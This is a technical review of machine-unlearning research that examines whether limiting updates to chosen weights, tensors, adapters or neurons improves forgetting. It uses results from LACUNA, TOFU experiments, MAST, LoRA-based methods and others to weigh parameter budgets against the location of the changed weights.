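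SIMU does not include a random mask of neurons for comparison, which would be easy to add and would matter most at 0.6%. *UNSEEN* (2026) also uses a small budget, training roughly the top 1% of a language model's parameters, but its argument for doing so is theoretical and includes no comparison with other masks.

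## Language models in which the storage location is known

When an informed mask does no better than a random one, the selection rule may have picked the wrong weights, or it may have picked the right ones and they may not matter much. The experiments on SalUn and WAGLE can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows where an ordinary network stores a given photograph or fact. Comparing two rules' choices doesn't settle the question either, since both rules could be wrong in the same way.

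Two research groups trained invented facts into chosen weights of a language model, so that they would know where the facts were stored. They then tested what happens when unlearning may change only those weights. One group concluded that targeting the right weights makes unlearning much better, and the other found that it makes no difference.

### Training personal data into chosen weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) continued pre-training two open language models, OLMo2 with about 1 billion weights and OLMo3 with about 7 billion. The new training data mixed ordinary text with material about 1,200 invented people, including their email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers.

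They split the people into six groups and gave each group its own mask. Training on text about a group's members could change only the weights in that group's mask, while training on ordinary text could change every weight. Each mask covered a random 5% of the attention and feedforward weights outside the last two layers, and no weight belonged to two masks. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three supplied the retain set. The facts to be forgotten therefore went into 15% of the maskable weights, the facts to be kept went into another 15%, and neither went into the remaining 70%.

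A final round of training taught the models to answer direct questions. For each of the four kinds of data, the forget and retain sets then each contained 100 people whose details the model could recite.

The masks could not have been much smaller, because neither model memorised enough to be useful when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights. Random 1% masks were enough in the reinforcement learning experiments of Adewuyi and colleagues, but those experiments trained a model to use abilities it largely had already, whereas a phone number is new information that the weights have to store. The masked updates may also have needed larger steps than the updates on ordinary text in the same training run.

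### Scoring where a method makes its changes

LACUNA's localization score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right location changed more than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, with ties counting as half. If two weights in the right location changed by 5 and 1, and three weights elsewhere changed by 4, 2 and 0, the weight from the right location changed more in four of the six possible pairs, so the score is 0.67. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and a score of 1 means that every weight in the right location changed more than every weight elsewhere.

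One measure of change is how far a weight moved. Another is whether unlearning moved it in the opposite direction from the one it took while the model learned the facts. Boglioni and colleagues computed several such measures and reported each method's best score, so an unlucky choice of measure can't explain a low score.

They evaluated three existing methods. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its original version, and it may change every weight. MemFlex trains only the modules where the gradients from the forget set and the retain set point in different directions. AlphaEdit, which was designed for rewriting facts, changes one matrix in each of a few early-to-middle feedforward layers, in directions chosen to leave other facts unchanged.

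SimNPO scored highest of the three at unlearning email addresses from the 1B model, with 0.515. A method that freed 15% of the weights and changed them all by similar amounts would get that score if its mask contained about 17.5% of the right weights. A random mask would be expected to contain 15% of them. On the 7B model, MemFlex and AlphaEdit scored 0.500 for every kind of data.

The design of the test partly explains these low scores. The masks consist of single weights scattered at random, so every module contains roughly the same share of masked weights, and a method that selects whole modules will score close to 0.5 however well it selects. Boglioni and colleagues also scored MemFlex and AlphaEdit only within the modules they edit. This didn't improve their scores, but neither method is built to pick out single weights inside a module. A test using masks made of whole neurons and attention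 heads would be fairer to such methods, and in early trials those masks stored the facts about equally well.

Unlike SalUn and WAGLE, none of the three ranks individual weights, so LACUNA has not yet been used to test the kind of selection rule it suits best.

### What the models forgot and what came back

To find out what perfect localization would achieve, Boglioni and colleagues built OracleGrad, which runs gradient difference on exactly the 15% of weights that hold the forgotten people's data. The table gives the percentage of each forgotten answer that the models still reproduced, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words):

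| Model | Data | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | OracleGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Email address | 63.2 | 36.8 | 17.7 | 1.6 |
| 1B | Phone number | 39.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| 1B | Birth city | 56.6 | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| 1B | Driver's licence | 64.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 7B | Email address | 37.1 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| 7B | Phone number | 29.5 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| 7B | Birth city | 46.5 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
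| 7B | Driver's licence | 14.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

OracleGrad has the lowest value, or ties for it, in five of the eight rows, but it did worse than SimNPO on phone numbers in both models. On the retained people, OracleGrad reproduced every answer in full. SimNPO did too, except in the 1B run on birth cities, where it dropped to 72.7%.

These figures are not compared with a retrained model, so some of the lowest could reflect overshoot. Email addresses often follow from a person's name, so a model never trained on that person's data might still predict part of the address.

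OracleGrad and SimNPO differ most in their effect on general knowledge. On the 7B model, SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of data removed, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5.

Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether the forgetting lasted. They trained each unlearned model briefly on other people's personal data and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's details it revealed at least once in many attempts. The leakage rates are charted without exact values, but the order for email addresses is clear. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked least.

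SimNPO and OracleGrad protected phone numbers and driver's licences equally well. MemFlex, which otherwise leaked a lot, revealed no phone numbers on the 7B model, and the paper does not explain why. The 7B model also leaked consistently less than the 1B model, which could mean that unlearning works better on it or that the test is too weak for a larger model.

SimNPO and OracleGrad mostly leaked the same people's details. There were few leaks, so this is only weak evidence that some facts are hard to remove whichever weights a method changes.

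### The right weights, or just fewer of them

OracleGrad's localization score was 0.915 on the 1B model and about 0.91 on the 7B model. OracleGrad can change only the weights in the right location, so these scores are not a finding about unlearning. The frozen weights all tie at zero change, and the score depends only on how many of the free weights moved. If 83% of them moved and the rest did not, perhaps because tiny updates were rounded away, the score would be 0.83 + 0.17/2 = 0.915.

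It is unclear whether the restriction to those weights caused the good results, because OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its loss, its parameter budget and the location of its free weights. Separating their effects would take two more runs of gradient difference, one with every weight free and one with a random 15% of the maskable weights free. Boglioni and colleagues report neither, so their experiment can't distinguish the benefit of changing the right weights from the benefit of changing fewer.

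The budget alone could easily explain the small drop on MMLU. The retain loss covers other people's personal details but no general text, so training does not penalize the model for losing general knowledge. Freezing 85% of the weights protects some of that knowledge regardless of which weights are trainable, much as masks helped AMUN when the retain set was missing. MemFlex, with a localization score of 0.500, also lost at most 1.5 points on MMLU with the 7B model.

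The leakage results are harder to dismiss, but they don't isolate the effect of location either. On the 1B model, AlphaEdit and MemFlex had failed to remove much of the email data, so some of the data that seemed to come back had never been removed. The three existing methods all scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on localization but leaked very different amounts, so something other than location must account for the differences among them. One possible cause is the length of training, since SimNPO and OracleGrad both ran for 200 passes over the data and MemFlex ran for 20.

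The comparison between MemFlex and OracleGrad on the 7B model favours the location hypothesis most. Both methods left 1.6% of the email addresses and reproduced the retained answers, yet MemFlex leaked far more after further training. Evidently, a method can suppress an answer without removing it. But MemFlex had also damaged the model in a way that cannot be seen in the headline figures. The model still ranked each correct token first for the retained people, but the probability it gave to their full answers had fallen to nearly zero in the email run, against 99.9% for OracleGrad. This damage makes MemFlex a poor stand-in for gradient difference on the wrong weights.

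### One algorithm, inside and outside the true location

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran the matched comparison that LACUNA lacks. They used TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, and two models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B.

Their unit of selection is the value vector. A feedforward layer computes a list of coefficients from its input, multiplies each coefficient by a fixed vector of weights, and adds up the results:

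layer output = coefficient 1 × vector 1 + coefficient 2 × vector 2 + ...

Earlier research suggests that these vectors hold much of a model's factual knowledge. In LLaMA-3.1-8B they make up a little under a quarter of the weights, so letting 10% of the vectors change gives a parameter budget of about 2.3%.

The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the 90% of the questions and answers that it should keep, with every weight free. This is also the retrained model that unlearning should match.
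2. Pick a random 10% of the value vectors and train the model on the forget set, changing only those.
3. Unlearn the forget set twice from this same starting point, once changing only the vectors from step 2 and once changing only a different random 10%.

The two runs use the same algorithm, learning rate and budget, and differ only in whether the vectors free to change are the ones that learned the data. Comparing a perfect mask with a completely wrong one is the most favorable test of localization.

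Lee and colleagues object to judging an unlearned model at a single point, because a method can always trade retention for more forgetting. They unlearn almost completely, then mix the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5% to get a series of models that have forgotten progressively more. For each mixture they measure extraction strength, the fraction of an answer the model can complete by itself. A model that can produce the rest of an answer only when given the first 30% has an extraction strength of 0.7. They plot retention against forgetting, and a larger area under the curve means a better trade-off.

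These are the areas for four unlearning algorithms, averaged over five random choices of vectors. WGA raises the loss on the forget set, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability. DPO trains the model to prefer an answer such as "I don't know". RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set in a random direction.

| Algorithm | LLaMA, true location | LLaMA, elsewhere | OLMo2, true location | OLMo2, elsewhere |
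|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The true location did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. No difference exceeded 0.007, and all the p-values were above 0.3. Five runs are not many, but the average difference across the eight comparisons was less than 0.001, so a benefit of any practical size seems unlikely. A smaller test on LUME's personal records gave 0.482 for the true location and 0.473 elsewhere.

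The measure can detect differences between masks. Lee and colleagues also compared existing selection rules with random choice at the same 10% of value vectors, on models that had learned TOFU in the ordinary way. On OLMo2, the random mask had an area of 0.582, against 0.517 for WAGLE's score and 0.508 for MemFlex's. On LLaMA, the gap between the random mask (0.529) and WAGLE (0.525) was much smaller. The random mask's learning rate in these runs was six times as high as WAGLE's, so larger steps could make up for a poor choice of vectors. Repeating the test with WAGLE's ranking of single weights at its usual 80% budget gave 0.536 for the random mask and 0.532 for WAGLE.

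All these methods look worse on a second measure, the logarithm of TOFU's forget quality at the mixture where the model's general usefulness has fallen to 95% of its original level. Values below about −3 fail TOFU's 0.05 threshold, and the best average in the controlled experiment was −8.56. Even when the location of the facts was known perfectly, the models remained easy to tell apart from the retrained one. Location might begin to matter for an algorithm that came closer to matching the retrained model.

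Lee and colleagues considered a related objection, that a loss on the model's answers guides training only indirectly, so training may not exploit a perfect mask. They therefore trained the free vectors to make every feedforward layer's output match the retrained model's. Training the wrong vectors matched those outputs about as well as training the right ones.

They conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on any particular set of weights. They tested only feedforward layers, and only facts that a model learned in a short final stage of training with most of its weights frozen. They admit that facts learned with no weights frozen may behave differently.

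Boglioni and colleagues cite this work as showing that success doesn't depend on changing the weights that localization techniques select. The work challenges their own argument more than that description suggests. Its main experiment used no localization technique, because the true location was known, as it is in LACUNA.

### The earlier dispute over editing facts

The same disagreement had already arisen over model editing, which replaces one fact in a language model with another. In 2023, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by Hase, Bansal and colleagues examined causal tracing, a technique that scrambles the subject of a sentence and finds the layers whose original activations restore the right answer. For 652 facts in the model GPT-J, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. They suggest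 this is because an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

The 94.7% is less striking than it sounds, because the main editing method succeeded more than 96% of the time in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Success varied more with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, but tracing still added at most about three percentage points.

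Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that causal tracing tends to find the parts of a model that turn a known fact into an answer, when the goal should be to find the parts that retrieve the fact. They studied facts about which sports athletes play, and located the feedforward layers after which a simple classifier could abruptly identify the sport from the model's activations. They then edited three models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, to change the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, and let the same number of weights change under each selection rule.

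After retraining on the true sports of half the athletes, models edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20% of the other half's sports, while models edited at locations chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63%. Edits confined to random masks of the same size also did worse than edits to the lookup layers. LACUNA lacks this random-mask control, but in this experiment the true location is only inferred. The retraining result comes from a single task. On other tasks, the models relearned the facts too easily or not at all, regardless of which weights had been edited.

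### How both results could hold

The results of LACUNA and the controlled experiment by Lee and colleagues can both be right, because their models store the retained facts differently. In LACUNA, facts about the people to be retained are stored in separate weights, and OracleGrad freezes all of those weights. Lee and colleagues taught their models about the retained authors with every weight trainable, so the right and wrong vectors both carry some of that knowledge, and changing either set puts it at similar risk. A perfect mask can therefore protect more of the retained knowledge in LACUNA. Ordinarily trained models are probably more like those of Lee and colleagues.

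They also measured different things. Lee and colleagues did not train their unlearned models further, so nobody knows whether the wrong vectors would have leaked more. The formula for the layer output shows why they might. Suppose that learning a fact added 0.3 to vector 1, and that a question about the fact gives vector 1 a coefficient of 2 and vector 2 a coefficient of 1. The fact then adds 0.6 to the output. Unlearning can subtract 0.3 from vector 1, or it can subtract 0.6 from vector 2 and leave vector 1 alone. The output is the same either way:

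- with vector 1 restored: 2 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 0
- with vector 2 changed instead: 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.6 = 0

If later training on unrelated data lowers the second coefficient from 1 to 0.5, the fact still contributes nothing when vector 1 was restored. When vector 2 was changed instead, the fact's contribution rises to 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, half its original value.

The cancellation also fails for other questions. For a question with coefficients of 1 and 2, the change adds 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9 to an output that should have stayed the same. A real layer has thousands of vectors, and training can search for a combination that cancels the forgotten facts and disturbs little else. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that such combinations are easy to find, at least on the questions they tested. Lasting removal is therefore the more plausible benefit of finding the right weights.

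Both groups released what is needed to check this. Someone could run gradient difference in LACUNA on a random 15% of the weights that hold no information about either the forgotten or the retained people, and tune it until it forgets as much as OracleGrad. Both resulting models would then get the same further training. If the one made with the random mask leaks no more than the OracleGrad one, the advantage came from the size of the budget.

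## Budgets counted in whole tensors and adapter weights

A mask over single weights saves no computation, because each training step still computes the whole gradient. Two other ways of limiting an update do reduce computation. One is to freeze whole tensors. A tensor is a block of weights that a program stores and processes as a unit, such as all the filters of one convolutional layer. The other is to freeze the original network and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Papers on both methods report the share of weights that are trainable, but this share can measure something quite different from a parameter budget.

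### Where the computation goes

A simple layer with N weights needs about N multiplications to compute its output for one example. In the backward pass, it needs about N more to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to its inputs, which the previous layer's gradients depend on, and another N to compute the gradient for its own weights. The table counts this work for a network of four equal layers, with N multiplications as one unit.

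| Weights free to change | Forward | Passing the signal back | Weight gradients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| A scattered 10% | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| First layer only | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Last layer only | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Graphics processors multiply full matrices so efficiently that computing only scattered entries of the weight gradient is usually slower than computing all of it, unless very few entries are needed.

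Freezing whole layers avoids computing their weight gradients, but backpropagation still has to reach the earliest trainable layer. Masks that free only layers near the output therefore need the least computation. In the layer comparison by Torkzadehmahani and colleagues, these masks were the least effective at inducing forgetting. The masks that induced forgetting well at small budgets freed the layers nearest the input, which requires backpropagation through the whole network.

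### MCU: freezing whole tensors

*Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, first released in May 2025 under another title, uses a tensor mask in a method called mode connectivity unlearning (MCU). MCU starts from two models, the original and one that another algorithm has already unlearned, by default with gradient difference. It then looks for a better model on a curve between them:

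model at t = (1 − t)² × original + 2t(1 − t) × control + t² × already unlearned

Each term is a full set of weights, and t runs from 0 to 1. Training runs gradient difference at randomly chosen points along the curve and updates only the control model, which bends the curve. The mask applies to the control model too. At the end, MCU estimates which t between 0.75 and 1 gives the best result.

MCU scores each tensor by dividing the length of its gradient by its number of weights. It rules out the tensors with the top 10% of scores on the retain set, then frees those that score highest on the forget set. The division favours small tensors, although it is meant to make tensors of different sizes comparable. If every weight has a gradient of 0.01, a tensor of 16 weights has a gradient of length 0.04 and a score of 0.0025. A tensor of 2,304 weights has a gradient of length 0.48 and a score of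 about 0.0002, twelve times lower. A mask that frees 10% of the tensors may therefore free much less than 10% of the weights.

With the share set to 10%, the mask gave a "75.23% speedup" in the backward pass when a random 10% of CIFAR-10 was removed from PreResNet-110, a 110-layer image classifier. If this means the backward pass ran 75% faster, its time fell by 43%. If it means the time fell by 75%, most of the free tensors must have been near the output, because skipping weight gradients alone can save only about half of the backward pass.

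With a random 10% mask, retain accuracy at t = 0.5 was 3.44 points lower than with MCU's own mask and test accuracy was 2.48 points lower, while forget accuracy differed by 1.32 points. However, the control model has the most influence at t = 0.5, where its weight is 0.5. Its weight falls to 0.375 at t = 0.75 and to zero at t = 1, so the choice of mask matters less for the models that MCU picks. The random mask could also have contained many more weights than MCU's mask, which selected mostly small tensors.

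The paper also put SalUn's single-weight mask into the same method, which gives a direct comparison of running times:

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 89.46 | 99.98 | 89.59 | 105.70 |
| MCU with SalUn's mask | 89.66 | 98.18 | 88.53 | 9.27 |
| MCU with its tensor mask | 89.71 | 98.69 | 89.11 | 6.82 |

The tensor mask saved about a quarter of the total time and did slightly less damage. A second single-weight mask, which also takes the retain set into account, as MCU's does, took 9.46 minutes and came about as close to the retrained model as the tensor mask. Choosing whole tensors therefore seems to sacrifice little accuracy here. All three totals include about three minutes to produce the already unlearned model, so the search along the curve took roughly 3.9 minutes with the tensor mask and 6.3 with SalUn's.

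MCU's mask limits computation, but not how many weights end up different from the original model's. The already unlearned model makes up 56% of the mixture at t = 0.75 and can differ from the original in every weight, so in the strict sense MCU's parameter budget is 100%.

### MAST: which tensors, or how many

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, tried to remove a skill rather than the set of facts targeted in *TOFU*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection. The model first learned to imitate worked solutions, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward for each answer that a program could confirm as correct.

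The forget set consists of 150 competition problems in geometry, number theory, and counting and probability. Zhou and colleagues measured damage on 200 competition problems of other kinds and on 256 GSM8K problems. Their method, MAST, raises the loss on the forget set but changes only selected attention tensors. These are the numbers of correct answers:

| Model | Forget problems (150) | Other competition problems (200) | GSM8K (256) |
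|---|---|---|---|
| Before both stages | 34 | 58 | 124 |
| After imitation | 43 | 79 | 191 |
| After reinforcement learning | 45 | 77 | 188 |
| Unlearned, all weights free | 22 | 56 | 172 |
| Unlearned, MAST | 37 | 76 | 190 |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) added only two correct answers on the forget set, so there was little "RLVR-induced reasoning" to remove. A model that had skipped that stage would score 43, and one that had skipped both stages would score 34. The full update pushed the score below both targets, while MAST ended between them.

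Each of the model's 28 layers has four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output, which makes 112 tensors in all. MAST scores each one by how reinforcement learning changed it:

score = off-principal share × log(1 + squared size of the change) × (1 + |cosine|)

The off-principal share is the fraction of the change that lies outside the main directions of the original matrix. The cosine measures how closely the change lines up with the gradient on the forget set. Zhou and colleagues report an off-principal share of 0.9998 and a cosine of 0.005 for the whole model. Unless individual tensors differ greatly from those values, the first and last factors are both close to 1, and the ranking depends mostly on the size of the change.

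Larger matrices have more room for a large change. In this model, each query or output matrix has six times as many weights as a key or value matrix, and MAST's top 96 tensors include every query and output matrix. The 16 omitted tensors are all key or value matrices and together hold only about 4% of the attention weights. The top 96 amount to a parameter budget of nearly 10%.

Zhou and colleagues then varied the number of tensors, keeping the learning rate the same:

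| Tensors free to change | Forget problems right | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0 |
| Top 32 | 44 | 1 |
| Top 88 | 39 | 6 |
| Top 96 | 37 | 8 |
| Top 104 | 39 | 6 |
| Whole model | 22 | 23 |

They conclude that the result depends on which tensors are updated, "not how many", because adding the eight tensors ranked 97 to 104 weakened the forgetting. But the two runs differed by only two answers out of 150. When they repeated the top-96 run with three random seeds, the scores were 37, 37 and 41, so chance can produce a difference twice as large.

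The number of tensors clearly mattered. The model lost one answer when only 32 tensors could change and 23 when all its weights could. Zhou and colleagues point out, as further evidence for the ranking, that the bottom 64 tensors produced almost no forgetting, with a score of 44. But the top 32 also scored 44. Smaller selections may simply have needed a larger learning rate.

A comparison with random tensors supports the ranking somewhat better. At a similar level of forgetting, models with 96 random tensors free solved 182 to 186 GSM8K problems, compared with 190 for the top 96. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.26 to 4.56 percentage points, so its lower end is less than one problem. The interval accounts for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs. Any two sets of 96 tensors out of 112 share at least 80, so the comparison tests the effect of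 swapping at most 16.

The evidence for freezing everything outside attention is stronger. At double its usual learning rate, MAST lowered the forget score to 28, and the model still solved 71 of the other competition problems and 182 of the GSM8K problems. No full update had a forget score close to 28, but linear interpolation between the two nearest runs gives about 63 and 176 at that level. Updating all 112 attention tensors would show whether MAST's ranking adds to this advantage.

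MAST was less selective on a second model, Qwen3-1.7B. It cut the forget score from 41 to 32, a loss of 6 percentage points, but it also cut the score on the other competition problems, which the model was supposed to keep solving, from 74 to 57, a loss of 8.5 points. The model kept its grade-school arithmetic.

### What an adapter changes

The most common adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which are the only weights that training changes:

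output = W × input + B × A × input

If B is a column with the entries 1, 2 and 3, and A is a row with the entries 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, their product is a full 3 × 3 matrix:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.9 |

Six trained numbers have changed all nine entries of the sum W + BA. The gap between the number of trained values and the number of changed entries grows with the size of the matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, has 131,072. That is 0.78% as many, but merging the adapter into the original network can change every weight in the matrix.

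However, training an adapter can't change each entry independently. In the small example, the nine entries form three rows, each a multiple of the same three numbers. A mask lets training change the chosen entries independently but keeps the rest fixed. For example, freeing only the diagonal of the large matrix gives a parameter budget of 0.02%, and training can then add 1 to every diagonal entry. No adapter with a rank below 4,096 can make that change. So even when a mask and an adapter both have a 1% budget, each allows some changes that the other doesn't.

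LoRA saves computation because it doesn't compute the gradient for the frozen matrix. The backward signal still has to pass through that matrix, so a step takes about two thirds as much computation as a full update, by the same count as before. The memory saving is often larger, because the optimiser Adam stores two running averages for every trained weight, and LoRA reduces the number of trained weights a hundredfold or more.

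### What happens at small shares

*FG-OrIU* (Feng, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters with nearly full updates on a face-recognition model. The model could recognize 100 people, and each method had to remove 20 of them in each of four rounds. Since each round removes whole classes, the correct forget accuracy is zero.

Their comparison included two methods from continual learning, a field that tries to teach a model new things without losing old ones. EWC penalises changes to weights that matter for the retained data, and DER++ rehearses stored examples together with the model's earlier outputs. Both first ran with 99.73% of the weights trainable, everything except the classification layer. They then ran again with LoRA adapters that had 1.28% as many weights as the model. These are the results after the first round, when the original model scored about 74% on both groups:

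| Method | Trainable weights | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 99.73% | 61.95 | 0.00 |
| EWC | 1.28% | 71.60 | 11.67 |
| DER++ | 99.73% | 65.90 | 0.00 |
| DER++ | 1.28% | 71.92 | 13.11 |
| GS-LoRA | 1.28% | 74.16 | 0.00 |
| FG-OrIU | 1.28% | 74.25 | 0.00 |

Both methods kept more and forgot less with the adapter. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the smaller share of trainable weights, but a smaller effective step would have the same effects, and they don't report retuning the learning rates. GS-LoRA and their own FG-OrIU, both designed for adapters, forgot completely with the same share of trainable weights, so 1.28% was enough for this task.

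FG-OrIU also changed what the network encoded. For each layer, it finds the directions in which the forgotten people's features vary most, then trains the adapters to remove those people's features from these directions. To check the result, Feng and colleagues froze each unlearned network and trained a new classification layer on all 100 people. With the earlier methods, the new layer recovered between 15% and 70% of the original accuracy on the forgotten people. With FG-OrIU, they found recovery infeasible. By contrast, Habbati and colleagues had found that training half of a network's weights on wrong labels left the forgotten class easy to recover. The loss seems to affect how much can be recovered more than the share of weights trained does.

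The adapters did not make unlearning faster. FG-OrIU took 4,000 seconds and GS-LoRA 2,700, compared with 2,100 for DER++ and 1,900 for another method that updated nearly all the weights. Total time depends on the time per step, the number of steps, and any extra work, such as finding the directions.

*MU-Bench* (Cheng and Amiri, 2024), a collection of nine unlearning tasks with images, text, speech and video, reports a much larger minimum. LoRA could not produce forgetting when the trainable weights were less than 50% of the model's size, even with a larger learning rate and longer training. Ranks of 8 or 16 are common, but a matrix with 768 rows and columns needs an adapter of rank 192 to reach 50%, and an adapter that large loses most of LoRA's advantage.

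FG-OrIU's results show that this can't be a general minimum. One likely reason for the difference is that MU-Bench's forget sets are a random 1% to 10% of the training examples, which are harder to remove than whole classes.

MU-Bench's definition of success may also raise the threshold. Cheng and Amiri reject the retrained model as a standard, partly because retrained models often still do well on the deleted data. They look for low performance on the forget set and count unlearning as failed when that performance stays close to performance on the retain set. But a retrained model that generalises well would also score similarly on the two sets, so some of those failures might have been close to the right result.

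The paper shows the threshold only in a chart and is inconsistent about what adapters achieve. It finds in its analysis that most methods can benefit from parameter-efficient training, but says in its list of future work that most do not. The paper is weak evidence for a limit at 50%, although it suggests that adapters of ordinary size can have trouble with scattered examples.

On language models, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) found worse retention instead in *SHRED*. SHRED needs no retain set. In each text to be forgotten, it selects the half of the tokens that the model gives the lowest probability, which tend to be names, dates and other specific details. It then trains the model to avoid the memorised token at those positions and to keep its original predictions everywhere else in the text.

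Hu and colleagues ran SHRED on 20 of TOFU's fictional authors, once updating every weight and once using rank-16 LoRA adapters on all the attention and feedforward matrices. Forgetting progressed almost identically in both runs, but the LoRA run settled about 8 points lower in utility, which combines performance on retained authors, real authors and world facts. In the face-recognition experiment, by contrast, switching from full updates to adapters made EWC and DER++ better at retaining the knowledge they were meant to keep.

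Hu and colleagues suggest that preserving the predictions at the other positions requires more freedom than a low-rank update allows. This is plausible, since the changes in an adapter are tied together and a correction for one token will easily affect others. But both runs used the same learning rate, and the experiment covered only one rank. Tuning LoRA's settings separately might have closed some of the gap, and repeating the experiment at several higher ranks would test the explanation directly.

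The same experiment also tested storing Adam's running averages with 8 bits per number while leaving every weight free to change. This halved the memory and roughly doubled the speed, with the same forgetting and utility as full precision. A developer who only wants to save memory and time would do better with this than with LoRA, at least for SHRED.

### Putting a mask on an adapter

An adapter can have a parameter budget in the strict sense if a mask covers the product of its two matrices. Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *SPARE*, do this for the image generator Stable Diffusion:

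output = W × input + (mask × BA) × input

The mask multiplies BA entry by entry, so the frozen entries of W keep their old values after merging. SPARE sets the mask by gradient size on the forget set, as SalUn does. It then trains the generator to produce a different style or object when asked for the unwanted one, such as another painter's style in place of Van Gogh's.

The mask removes most of LoRA's reduction in computation. Ordinarily, the program can compute the gradients for B and A from small products, without forming the gradient for the full matrix. The mask makes that full gradient necessary, because it has to be applied to each entry before the program combines the entries into gradients for B and A. The mask doesn't make the adapter smaller either, since training still adjusts every number in B and A. Mola and colleagues nevertheless describe the masked version as having a significantly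 smaller parameter footprint.

Their main results come from adapters trained for 1,500 steps without a mask. They tested a mask that frees 50% of the weights on ten styles and ten objects, but with only 500 training steps. In the table, forgetting is the share of images in which a classifier no longer recognises the unwanted style or object. Retention is the classifier's accuracy on other concepts of the same kind.

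| Removed | Mask | Steps | Forgetting | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles | None | 1,500 | 99.96 | 99.45 |
| Styles | 50% free | 500 | 100.00 | 98.04 |
| Objects | None | 1,500 | 98.55 | 97.88 |
| Objects | 50% free | 500 | 95.20 | 94.69 |

The masked adapters did slightly worse on everything except removing styles. Their lower retention is surprising because the method is meant to protect other concepts, but the mask may not have caused it. SPARE's loss also trains the model to reproduce its original behaviour on the retained concepts, and the masked runs had less time for this because they lasted only 500 steps. They also covered fewer concepts than the main test. An unmasked run of 500 steps on the same twenty concepts would isolate the effect of the mask.

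Mola and colleagues expect masks to matter most when no suitable retain set is available, which is also when SalUn's mask helped AMUN.

SPARE's adapters take up only 3.1 megabytes, and a developer can remove one to restore the original behaviour. This is convenient for switching off a style in a product, but it is a drawback for a request to delete personal data, because the model's original weights still hold everything they learned until someone merges the adapter and discards the original weights.

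### Turning neurons down

NeuMuter, a 2025 method for language models, selects only 1% of the neurons in the feedforward layers. It changes how strongly their outputs count instead of retraining their weights, so its small budget does not necessarily conflict with WAGLE's large ones.

Modulating a neuron adds one more factor to its usual contribution of coefficient times vector:

contribution = factor × coefficient × vector

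A factor of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and a factor of 0 silences it. Suppose a neuron has a coefficient of 5 when the model reproduces a passage it should forget, and 0.1 on ordinary text. Silencing it removes 5 times its vector in the first case and only 0.1 times its vector in the second. The model doesn't have to learn a new answer, so the method needs no room to store one. The method does need neurons that are much more active on the text to be forgotten than on other text, because silencing neurons that are important for both would damage both.

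Multiplying a neuron's output by a factor has the same effect as multiplying every weight in its vector by that factor. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, 1% of the feedforward neurons would be about 4,600, each with a vector of 4,096 weights. Changing 4,600 factors would therefore be equivalent to rescaling 19 million weights, a parameter budget of 0.23%. Selective Synaptic Dampening also rescales weights instead of training them, and it too needed to change only a small share of them.

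Rescaling can weaken or strengthen what a neuron already contributes, but it can't change the direction of the neuron's vector. If other neurons hold copies of the same passage, the model may still produce it. As with a separate adapter, anyone who can reset the factors to 1 can restore the original model.
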